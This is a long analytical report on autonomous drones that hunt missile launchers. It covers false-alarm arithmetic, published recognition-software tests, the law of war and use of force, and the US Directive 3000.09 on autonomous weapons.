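If the system is to find 45 launchers and be right in 95% of its flags, it can flag only two or three other vehicles in the whole country, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 8,400. To be 95% confident that a system was that good, testers would have to show it about 25,000 different vehicles that are not launchers, in conditions like those of the war, without a false alarm.

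Adding a second sensor is, in theory, a better way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the drone strikes only if two systems, each with the middle threshold's rates, both flag the vehicle. If their mistakes are independent, the joint false-alarm rate is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Together they would flag about 40 launchers and two other vehicles, so about 95% of the flagged vehicles would be launchers. But the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A lorry carrying a long metal tank may look like a launcher on both radar and camera because of its shape. Looking at the same lorry again with the same sensor helps even less.

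### Decoys and lorries

If there are also 100 decoys and 70% of them pass as launchers, the system at the middle threshold flags 45 launchers, 200 ordinary vehicles and 70 decoys. The share of flags that are correct falls from 18% to about 14%. It falls much further for a more accurate system, from 95% to 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,400. Even a system that never mistook an ordinary vehicle for a launcher could not exceed 39%, because it would still flag 70 decoys along with the 45 launchers.

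The single percentage does not distinguish between mistakes that are morally different. Hitting a decoy wastes a weapon, reveals the drone's presence and may lead its owners to think they have destroyed a launcher, whereas hitting a civilian lorry may kill the driver and anyone nearby. In the example with decoys and the stricter false-alarm rate, 62% of the strikes are mistakes, but only 2% hit ordinary vehicles. In the original example, without decoys, 82% of the strikes are mistakes and all of them hit ordinary vehicles. An army short of weapons might dislike both systems, but the one in the original example is far worse for civilians.

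Any test result for such a weapon should therefore give the two error rates separately. Hitting a decoy can still do harm, since its owner can park it beside a village.

### When the search starts from something known

Searching a whole country is the hardest case. The formula's result depends heavily on the number of other vehicles per launcher, which a commander can change without improving the software.

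Suppose a satellite detects a launch, and the launcher drives off at 30 miles an hour. The later the drone arrives, the larger the circle where the launcher could be, and the more of the 19,950 other vehicles will be inside it, if they are spread evenly over an area the size of North Korea. The figures in the table are for the middle threshold, with only one launcher in the circle.

| Where the system looks | Other vehicles per launcher | Flags that are right |
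| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole country | 399 | 18% |
| Around a launch, after 30 minutes | 303 | 23% |
| Around a launch, after 10 minutes | 34 | 73% |
| Around a launch, after 2 minutes | 1.3 | 99% |
| At a tunnel where half the heavy vehicles that come out are launchers | 1 | 99% |

The same mediocre software is nearly useless in the first row and impressive in the last. Traffic is not spread evenly, and a launcher may flee along the road with the most lorries. It may also have reached a tunnel already, in which case any flag is a mistake. If there is only a 50% chance that the launcher is still in the open after ten minutes, the share of correct flags falls from 73% to 57%.

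Watching a known shelter does less to stop a machine from mistaking decoys for launchers. If launchers, supply lorries and decoys come out of the tunnel equally often, only 56% of the machine's flags are right, and almost all the wrong ones are decoys. The case for letting a machine strike therefore looks strongest at a watched tunnel or moments after a launch, but these are also the situations in which human operators find a launcher easiest to recognise.

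### What published tests have found

Researchers have published no field test of how well software recognises North Korean launchers, and armed forces keep their own results secret. Public tests use tanks, armoured vehicles, civilian lorries and scale models. These tests show how accuracy changes between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which matters more for an autonomous weapon than the best laboratory score.

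For more than 25 years, radar researchers have measured progress with MSTAR, a set of American radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern software identifies the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a thin frame of ground, and trained the software on what remained. The software still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the 99% score could therefore come from the ground around each vehicle, a weakness researchers had already noticed in 2004.

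Shaya then used a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. After training in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, the software was right 97% of the time on new pictures from the same places. Among factories, city streets and woods it was right only 23% of the time. Hiding the background raised that to 31%, which shows that the unfamiliar surroundings caused some of the errors, but most of the errors remained. A larger model, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new places.

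Choosing among 40 types, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a launcher from everything else, so a fall to 23% doesn't mean that a launcher detector would fail three times out of four. The size of the fall is still worrying, because a drone over North Korea would be searching valleys that nobody had been able to photograph with launchers in them.

Accuracy also depends on the radar's viewing angle. With a limited number of training pictures, the software was right 83–89% of the time at angles it had trained on, 57% of the time when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. In another experiment, Shaya gave the software pictures of most vehicle types from the new angle but left out a few. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised the missing types only 9% of the time and mistook about 90% of their pictures for types it had seen from that angle.

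A classifier of this kind does not label new objects "unknown". It may mistake a new North Korean launcher for a lorry, or an unfamiliar lorry for a launcher. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system pass the picture to an analyst when the gap is too large, which is possible because the radar's angle is always known. A drone without a radio link could not do this and would have to hold its fire.

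#### Concealment, video and small targets

Camouflage causes a similar drop in ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. The software scored 86.6 out of 100 for finding and correctly naming uncamouflaged vehicles, and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. The photographs were taken close up from the ground and the vehicles generally remained easy to see, so the software mostly failed at telling similar types apart.

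The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing crude black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so much of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. Scores improved greatly for the kinds of camouflage that the generator could imitate well, but did not improve, and perhaps fell slightly, for a specialised military kind that it could not. Training can therefore recover much of the loss if the engineers know roughly what camouflage the enemy will use.

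*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model, without task-specific training, on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model identified the kind of vehicle correctly 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The paper attributes these differences to the quality of the videos. An average would hide the low score on the second video, and a commander who tested the model only on the third would expect far too much of it.

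The model worked on vehicles already cut out of the video, whereas a drone has to find them first. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with eight families of publicly available models on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The models had to find people and vehicles but did not have to identify the type of vehicle. The best scored just under 30 out of 100, and none reached 10 on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial footage from about 18 to 27 but lowered its score on footage from the ground.

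Those scores came from strict marking, which penalised a model that found a tank but drew its box without the gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter to a crew. The models had also not been trained for military use, and the study's main conclusion is that such training is still essential. A military system should do much better. But the weakness with small objects is a problem for a drone that flies high enough to search a whole valley, because it could find a launcher and miss the much smaller people standing around it.

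In the test closest to a launcher hunt, Wang and colleagues photographed scale models from a drone, using three cameras. The models were metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep, and each typically filled less than a three-thousandth of the picture. With all three cameras, the system found 70% of the targets, and 90% of its detections were right. With the best single camera, it found 62%. Speed was no obstacle, because the software took 16 milliseconds per image on a computer small enough for the drone.

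That 90% would not hold in a real search. Nearly every picture in the test seems to have contained a target, whereas the invented country has 399 other vehicles for each launcher. The paper also notes a gap between scale models and real vehicles, and predicts problems with fog, cloud and faster aircraft.

#### Where better training data might come from

More suitable training data would probably raise all these scores. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing military images, improved in this way, according to ARI, a Washington advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal strikes. Maven's early training data came mainly from the war in Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it helped little until they added satellite pictures of Ukraine to the data.

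The war in Ukraine has since produced a huge amount of data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Few of those hours are likely to show a North Korean launcher. For many types of North Korean launcher, an attacker would have only parade footage, state photographs and occasional satellite pictures, and might have to fill the gaps with simulated images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that vehicles in a real operation may differ significantly from the computer models that engineers used to simulate radar pictures for training.

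These tests used fairly small research systems, and a well-funded military programme with secret data may already be well ahead of them. Such a programme is less likely to have solved the general problem that accuracy falls when the place, the angle or the enemy's concealment differs from the training pictures, and an enemy at war has every reason to create such differences.

### What an image cannot show

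Even a perfect classifier would establish only that the vehicle is a launcher. Whether an attack makes sense or is lawful can depend on facts the sensors do not record.

A raised missile suggests that the launcher is armed, but a closed tube looks the same whether it is full or empty. An image also won't usually show whether a warhead is nuclear. Other intelligence, such as the vehicle's unit or the guards that travel with it, may help, but a drone that compares shapes with a stored profile doesn't have that information unless someone supplies it.

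A warm engine suggests somebody drove the vehicle recently. It doesn't show whether the crew are in the cab, asleep in a nearby hut or gone for good. A camera close enough to see people might record soldiers walking away with their hands up, but software trained to recognise vehicles has no label for surrender. Surrendering soldiers may not be visible from high above or on radar.

Liezenga and colleagues also note that, because their models reported only "vehicle" or "person", a human operator would still have to judge how much of a threat each one posed. More detailed labels would reduce the need for that judgement but not remove it, because threat depends on what the crew are about to do. Video helps more than a single image because it can show a vehicle stopping, lowering its jacks and beginning to raise a missile, which makes the crew's purpose fairly clear.

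### Whether people do better

A fair comparison between these machines and people has to allow for human mistakes. The American aircrews who hunted launchers in 1991 mostly hit decoys, tanker lorries and other lookalikes. Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for people identifying launchers in modern drone video, so there is no human figure to compare with the machine's 90% and 1%.

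Rare targets cause the same problem for people. If an analyst mistook 1% of lorries for launchers and searched the same 20,000 vehicles, about four in five of the vehicles they identified as launchers would be lorries. In practice, analysts can avoid mistakes by asking for a second sensor, telephoning someone who knows the base, waiting to see what the vehicle does, or saying that they cannot tell. They may also notice a trick. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warned in 2019 that people could fool neural networks, the software behind most modern classifiers, into giving wrong answers with high confidence. ARI argues that people can often recognise such attacks when the software cannot, although the best Iraqi decoys in 1991 fooled people too.

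These advantages disappear if the reviewer accepts whatever the machine suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias, and time pressure makes it stronger. ARI illustrates it with the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. When it shot down the first, a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Soon afterwards an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft.

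In the second case, the officer seems not to have known, or to have forgotten, what the command would do, although ARI treats the case as a human ratifying a machine's decision. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other. More time might have let the Tornado's operator question the machine, but the officer in the second case needed controls that did what their user expected.

Time is less of a problem with launchers than with aircraft, at least for a single decision. ARI, drawing partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. A launcher moving at 30 miles an hour covers about 100 yards in seven seconds, and a drone overhead can easily follow it. Judging a half-hidden vehicle probably takes longer than judging a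 road, but a useful check need not take the three minutes that South Korea's plan allowed for a decision.

The volume of recommendations may be the greater danger. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, partly thanks to AI, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Many people shared the work, and planners had presumably prepared many of the strikes beforehand, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. An analyst who receives hundreds of them in a shift may struggle to do so.

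We can calculate how much a hurried reviewer matters in the invented country, assuming it has no decoys. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 95% of the launchers that the system flags and 10% of the other vehicles it flags. A hurried reviewer approves half of all flags without looking and checks the rest carefully.

| Threshold | Reviewer | Launchers struck | Other vehicles struck | Strikes that are right |
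| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | None | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| Middle | Hurried | 44 | 110 | 29% |
| Middle | Careful | 43 | 20 | 68% |
| High | None | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| High | Careful | 29 | 1 | 97% |

With the same threshold, even the hurried reviewer saves 90 lorries while wrongly rejecting one launcher. But an army might choose a lower threshold because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. If that person is hurried, 110 lorries are struck, which is worse for civilians than the 10 struck by an autonomous weapon with a high threshold. However, that autonomous weapon also fails to attack 20 of the 50 launchers.

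The careful reviewer's figures also depend on the person seeing something the classifier missed. If both have only the same blurred picture, the reviewer may be little better than the classifier at telling a lorry from a launcher, and a good decoy will probably fool both. A reviewer with a second sensor, or a record of where the vehicle came from, has a much better chance of catching the error.

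## How the law of war applies

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan attacks and decide to carry them out. These duties apply equally to targets of opportunity. Under the Australian Defence Force's *Targeting* (2009), deliberate and dynamic attacks follow the same process and differ only in how forces execute them, and legal obligations apply to both. No treaty sets a minimum accuracy for weapons that hunt launchers.

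### The main rules and whom they bind

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction, in Articles 48 and 51, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. An attack that nobody has aimed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

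The rule of proportionality, set out in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule allows some attacks that will kill civilians, and it doesn't specify how many deaths are too many.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as possible. They must warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If two targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

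North Korea and South Korea have both joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. They must still follow customary law, which consists of rules that states follow as obligations even without a treaty. The core of all three rules is customary, but the protocol and customary law differ in details, such as what an attacker must do when in doubt.

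Governments agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how, according to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). Many of these disagreements are old disputes over interpretation that the new weapons have made sharper.

### One launcher in three places

Suppose a war has begun. A North Korean crew drives a loaded launcher along an empty mountain road, stops under a bridge that carries civilian traffic, and then hides in a barn beside a village.

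The launcher is normally a lawful target in all three places. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A launcher contributes by its nature, because it is a weapon. Destroying it brings an advantage as long as the enemy can still use it, which might not be true of a wreck or a parade mock-up.

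On an empty road, the attacker may need to do little more than confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and consider what its warhead could release if struck.

When the launcher is under the bridge, the attacker has to count the people above it. Suppose that six cars a minute cross at random and each spends ten seconds on the bridge. On average, one car carrying two people is on the bridge, but the bridge is empty about 37% of the time. At night, with one car every ten minutes, it is empty 98% of the time. An operator who can see the road can wait for a gap, which usually comes within a minute, although the gap has to last until the weapon lands. Software could do the same if it reliably detected cars. The attacker must also count foreseeable later harm, for example if the bridge collapses and ambulances can no longer reach a hospital.

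Attacking a North Korean launcher inside a barn would endanger families in the nearby houses. A warning would protect them but would also alert the crew, so the attacker might instead use a smaller weapon or wait for the launcher to leave. North Korea would probably be breaking its duty to keep military objectives away from civilians, but under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I the attacker would still have its duties to the villagers.

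The barn also raises a difficulty specific to autonomous weapons. A drone cannot match a launcher to its profile through a roof, so someone would have to send it to attack the barn itself. The barn is a military objective only while the enemy is using it, so it loses that status when the launcher drives out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes ruling out such targets in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. The paper gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers earlier but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Under this proposal, a drone could attack the launcher on the road but not the barn.

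### Mistaken lorries and doubt

All this assumes that the vehicle is a launcher. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that when the targets are vehicles, distinction mostly requires recognising objects, which a machine can do. It also argues that critics wrongly apply the rule to the weapon itself, when the rule governs each use of a weapon. Software that confuses launchers with cranes might be lawful to use in a desert but unlawful to use near a building site.

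The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees that much depends on where the weapon is used but is stricter about predictable mistakes. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle and should expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* discusses a similar case, in which an anti-tank weapon searches an area where civilian construction vehicles are working. It concludes that the attack could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon distinguishes better, and the danger to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

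The ICRC's test seems right for a countrywide search in which the software flags 200 other vehicles along with 45 launchers. But it seems too strict for a watched tunnel where one flag in a hundred is wrong, because human crews also make mistakes at some predictable rate.

Under Articles 50 and 52 of the protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, and must make a similar presumption about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as lorries and barns. Governments disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack, as Sari documents. Britain applies the presumption only where there is "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which rules out attacks based on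 speculation.

The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). A new passage, quoted by the Lieber Institute, says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute points out that the manual does not state how much information overcomes the presumption. According to Voss's *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (2023), the Pentagon also revised its guidance on verifying targets but left commanders unsure how to apply the changes.

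The accuracy figures for the invented country with 50 launchers and 20,000 heavy vehicles show how much the choice of standard matters. When the software searches the whole country at the middle threshold, only 18% of its flags are right, so it fails even Norway's test. Ten minutes after a launch, 73% are right and it passes. If there is an even chance that the launcher has already reached a tunnel, the share falls to 57%, which is still more likely than not, but few people would call it reasonable certainty.

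The software might give the vehicle the same score in all three cases. Sari argues that a machine can comply with the presumption by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if the level reflects how many launchers and lorries are likely to be in the area, which the picture alone does not show. Sari also doubts that one level of certainty suits every attack. An attacker might reasonably accept more doubt about a raised missile on an empty road than about a closed vehicle beside a village.

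### Judging proportionality in advance

Even when a weapon is autonomous, someone has to judge whether the civilian harm from a strike would be excessive. An operator who strikes a launcher under a bridge can look at the traffic first, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a valley does not know whether it will find the launcher on a road, under a bridge or beside a village.

According to the ICRC, the commander must be satisfied before activating the drone that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, because by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. This judgment has to cover the whole search area and the full duration of the search, allowing for changes that people can reasonably foresee. The ICRC regards each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and points out that a treaty on landmines similarly applies many of its rules from the moment soldiers lay the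 mine.

This is a demanding test, because the commander cannot rely on averages. Suppose that a loaded launcher is worth two civilian deaths in the commander's judgment but not fifteen, and that the staff make these estimates:

| Where the drone finds the launcher | Chance | Expected civilian deaths if it strikes | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 90% | 0 | 0 |
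| Under the bridge | 8% | 2 | 0.16 |
| Beside the village | 2% | 15 | 0.30 |
| Whole valley | 100% | | 0.46 |

A commander who approves the whole valley as a search area because an average of less than half a death looks acceptable has also approved the strike beside the village, which they would have refused if asked about it separately. Leaving the village out of the search area gives up one chance in fifty of hitting the launcher and removes about two-thirds of the expected deaths.

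The military advantage can change too, because destroying a launcher is less useful if it has already fired its missile. A cautious commander therefore has to compare the greatest harm that any permitted strike might do with the smallest advantage it might bring.

Commanders may sometimes judge several strikes together. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes serve one larger attack, such as one on an air-defence system with many radars. Strikes on three launchers preparing a joint salvo might qualify, but strikes on launchers that a drone happens to find over two hours probably would not.

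Because so much can vary, the ICRC would allow advance approval only under tight limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Many existing weapons are not designed to work within such limits. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that current models designed to attack people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. It warns that the precise target is unclear at launch, and that long flights over wide areas put more time and distance between a person's judgment and the strike.

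Sari thinks the ICRC has chosen the wrong moment. The duty to verify includes confirming the particular vehicle, and neither that nor weighing the civilian harm can be done until the drone finds it. Courts have also insisted on judging attacks case by case. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the judges refused to accept that the general character of the zones attacked in Sarajevo made the attacks lawful. A commander could not defend a strike on a lorry merely by showing that launchers often use the valley.

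On this view, the duties continue after activation, and an army can meet them in three ways:

- The drone sends its pictures to a person, who makes the judgment. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The drone makes the judgment itself. Sari notes near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that present AI systems are not capable of it.
- The drone holds its fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the software but makes the weapon much less useful, and it is hard to avoid every risk to civilian property.

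Sari also objects that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it requires a person to make the legal judgment about each particular vehicle. Neither the ICRC nor most governments accept that conclusion. Sari would therefore allow a machine to do all of the verification if it is good enough and if waiting for a person would create too great a military disadvantage.

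That exception is narrow. Sari thinks that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires involving a person who could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. If a drone can follow a launcher along a road and has a working link, it is hard to argue that its operator cannot spare seven seconds to look. The argument for leaving the person out is stronger if the link has failed and the missile is upright. Even then, the ICRC would not accept the limits of the army's chosen weapon as an excuse if another available weapon would have allowed the check.

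For the empty road, the two views lead to similar limits in practice: a small area, a short search and an order to hold fire near people or buildings. They differ in principle about the bridge and the village, but Sari doubts that present machines can judge proportionality, so under both views those strikes would be left to people for now.

### When the facts change

Under Article 57, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it is clear that they have the wrong kind of target or that too many civilians would be harmed. Refugees may start walking through the valley half an hour after the drone takes off. The commander's judgment at five o'clock that the valley was empty would then be out of date. If refugees arrive at the rate assumed earlier for stray vehicles, once every ten hours, the chance that some arrive during a two-hour search is 18%.

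If the drone has a radio link, the commander can call it back. If the drone has lost contact, the commander may know about the refugees but be unable to do anything. The drone may also have filmed the refugees but lack software that recognises what their presence means. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to allow people to intervene in time. Where that is impossible, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself, with a backup that switches the weapon off once it no longer serves its purpose.

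Losing control of a weapon after launch does not by itself make it unlawful, since an artillery shell cannot be recalled either. But a shell lands within a minute or so at a place someone has chosen, while the drone flies for two hours and may strike anywhere in the valley. The longer and wider the search, the more control an army gives up by choosing a weapon it cannot recall.

### The people in the launcher

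The target profile describes a vehicle, but a strike on a crewed launcher will probably kill the people in and around it. The crew are combatants, so an enemy may lawfully kill them and does not have to wait until they leave the vehicle.

Article 41 protects soldiers who are prisoners, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, provided that they do not fight on or try to escape. The ICRC doubts that machines can recognise such people reliably. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier who is putting down a weapon and one who is about to raise it. This is one reason the ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict those that target objects. Under that proposal, a drone that hunts launchers would be allowed, with restrictions, even though its strikes would regularly kill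 people.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives this concern less weight, arguing that soldiers who surrender have to make it clear and that machines can already recognise raised hands. The law also expects less of attackers who have a poorer view. Infantry clearing a trench, for example, may have to notice that an enemy soldier is helpless even if a pilot overhead could not. By this reasoning, a drone that cannot make out a launcher's crew is in no worse a legal position than a bomber at the same height.

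The comparison with a bomber fails if the drone's camera captures the crew but its software has no way to respond to them. A human operator who saw soldiers walking away with their hands up could let them get clear and then destroy the empty launcher, whereas a drone that checks only for vehicles would strike at once. The proportionality rule may not protect these soldiers, because its text covers harm to civilians and does not mention combatants who have surrendered.

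Some of the people near the launcher may be civilians, such as a hired crane driver. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Even a lawyer would find it difficult to decide whether helping to load a missile counts as direct participation, and the only information available to a drone is an image of a person beside a crane.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

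A drone cannot commit a crime, even if it destroys a bus it mistook for a launcher. The June 2026 draft by negotiators at the United Nations states that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". Sari also cites the British military manual, which places the duty of precaution on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers.

Each person's liability depends on what they knew and did. A commander who sent the drone over a busy road, knowing it would cause excessive civilian deaths, may have committed a war crime. A technician who carelessly loaded an old profile is more likely to face military discipline. An engineer who concealed failed tests might face prosecution under national law.

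If everyone acted reasonably, there may be no violation. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, and its drafters rejected a duty to guarantee it. Courts also judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. For an autonomous weapon, the last human decision is usually the activation, so a court would ask what the commander could have known then about the traffic, the weather and the test results. A commander who made no effort to find out would have a poor defence. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the available technical means to identify targets.

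Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is itself responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. This does not require proof that any individual committed a crime. Under Article 36, states that have joined the protocol must review new weapons before using them. The ICRC wants a fresh review if a software change affects how a weapon selects targets. Retraining a drone to recognise a new launcher might be such a change.

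Strikes by human pilots can already cause harm for which no one is guilty, because pilots make honest mistakes. Fault is harder to establish with an autonomous weapon, because a bad strike may result from small errors by an engineer, a tester, an intelligence officer and a commander. The rules on command responsibility are hard to apply because a drone is not a subordinate, and the rules cover commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates.

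### Striking before a war begins

The rules described so far govern how armed forces fight. A strike can satisfy all of them and still be illegal under a separate body of law, based mainly on the United Nations Charter, that governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council has authorised and self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs".

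South Korea's Kill Chain is meant to hit launchers before they fire, so its legality depends partly on when a state may act in self-defence. Some lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and require an attack to have started. Many others accept self-defence against an imminent attack but disagree about how close the attack must be. The United States has generally taken a broad view of imminence. The 1953 armistice stopped the Korean War without a peace treaty, and some people argue that the war therefore never legally ended. That would not make every missile launcher a lawful target today, because both Koreas have since joined the United Nations and accepted the Charter's limits on force.

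Suppose that, in peacetime, a drone destroys a launcher on an empty road just as its crew raise the missile. No civilians are nearby and the drone has identified the launcher correctly, so the strike complies with distinction and proportionality. But if the crew were preparing a test, as North Korean crews have often done, the strike would probably still be an illegal use of force. If an attack was imminent, South Korea might have a right to defend itself, but it would still have to protect the families beside the barn.

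Self-defence also has a proportionality requirement, which is easy to confuse with the rule about civilian harm. The force as a whole must be no more than the state needs to stop the attack. Destroying one launcher to stop one missile might meet this requirement, but destroying every launcher in the country might not.

A drone can detect that a missile is upright, but a match with its target profile cannot show whether North Korea's leaders have ordered an attack or a test. Evidence of their intent is more likely to come from intercepted orders, the movements of other units and the political situation, and a government has to judge that evidence before anyone activates the weapon.

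## Government policies and the United Nations talks

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to check the particular vehicle before a drone strikes it. Governments can settle the question for their own forces or agree on a common rule. The best-known national rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023.

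### What the American directive permits

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or use the phrase "human in the loop". Suppose an American commander sends a drone to search one valley for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches its launcher profile, and the drone finds a launcher that nobody expected to be there. The directive would permit the strike if the drone had passed the Pentagon's reviews and the commander had authority to order such a search.

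The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The judgment covers how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, but nobody has to steer it or confirm its target. In the valley example, the commander exercises that judgment before take-off by deciding that launchers are worth attacking, that the valley and the two-hour period are suitable, and that the software is good enough.

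Horowitz describes a missile fired at enemy aircraft in a place where communications are jammed. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target using image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgments in this attack and thinks the missile differs from a present-day radar-guided one mainly in having a smarter seeker. In a harder example, a commander sends out uncrewed aircraft authorised to shoot down enemy bombers, and the aircraft fire when they identify one. The commander remains responsible for what the aircraft do.

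Autonomy is harder to justify for launchers than for bombers. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner", and an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many different situations and targets. A launcher hunt seems to fall between the bomber and tank cases. A launcher is large and fairly distinctive, so hunting one on a guarded track outside a missile base is closer to the bomber case, but on a public road it mixes with lorries and cranes, which makes the hunt closer to the tank case.

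#### Limits on area, time and error

Testers must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or request further input from an operator. This would bar a weapon sent to attack a radar from striking a launcher on the way, unless someone had approved attacks on both.

However, the directive does not set a maximum area or time. Under the assumptions used earlier for stray vehicles that match the profile, the chance of meeting at least one is 18% in a two-hour search of one valley and 98% in a ten-hour search of an area four times as large. A commander could intend either search, and the directive does not distinguish between them.

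Testing also has to be realistic, with an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. For a weapon that hunts missile launchers, that should mean decoys, nets and disguised lorries. This may be the directive's most demanding rule, because recognition software tends to do much worse with camouflage and in new surroundings. But no published error rate exists that a weapon has to meet, and Horowitz regards some accidents as inevitable. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers have to evaluate it again.

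#### Senior review and the ways around it

Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the ordinary checks. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The first two and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before forces can field it. Research, prototypes and early experiments don't need these approvals, so a company could build and fly a drone that hunts missile launchers before any of these officials had considered it.

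Autonomous systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the Pentagon's review, as are non-lethal ones. A drone searching North Korean valleys does not fit the exemption for defensive systems well, even if the missile it destroys was aimed at an American base. A waiver is the more likely way around the review. The deputy secretary of defense can grant one for "urgent military need", and a war in which North Korea was firing missiles at Seoul would be an obvious occasion. A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to report annually, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Neither law gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon.

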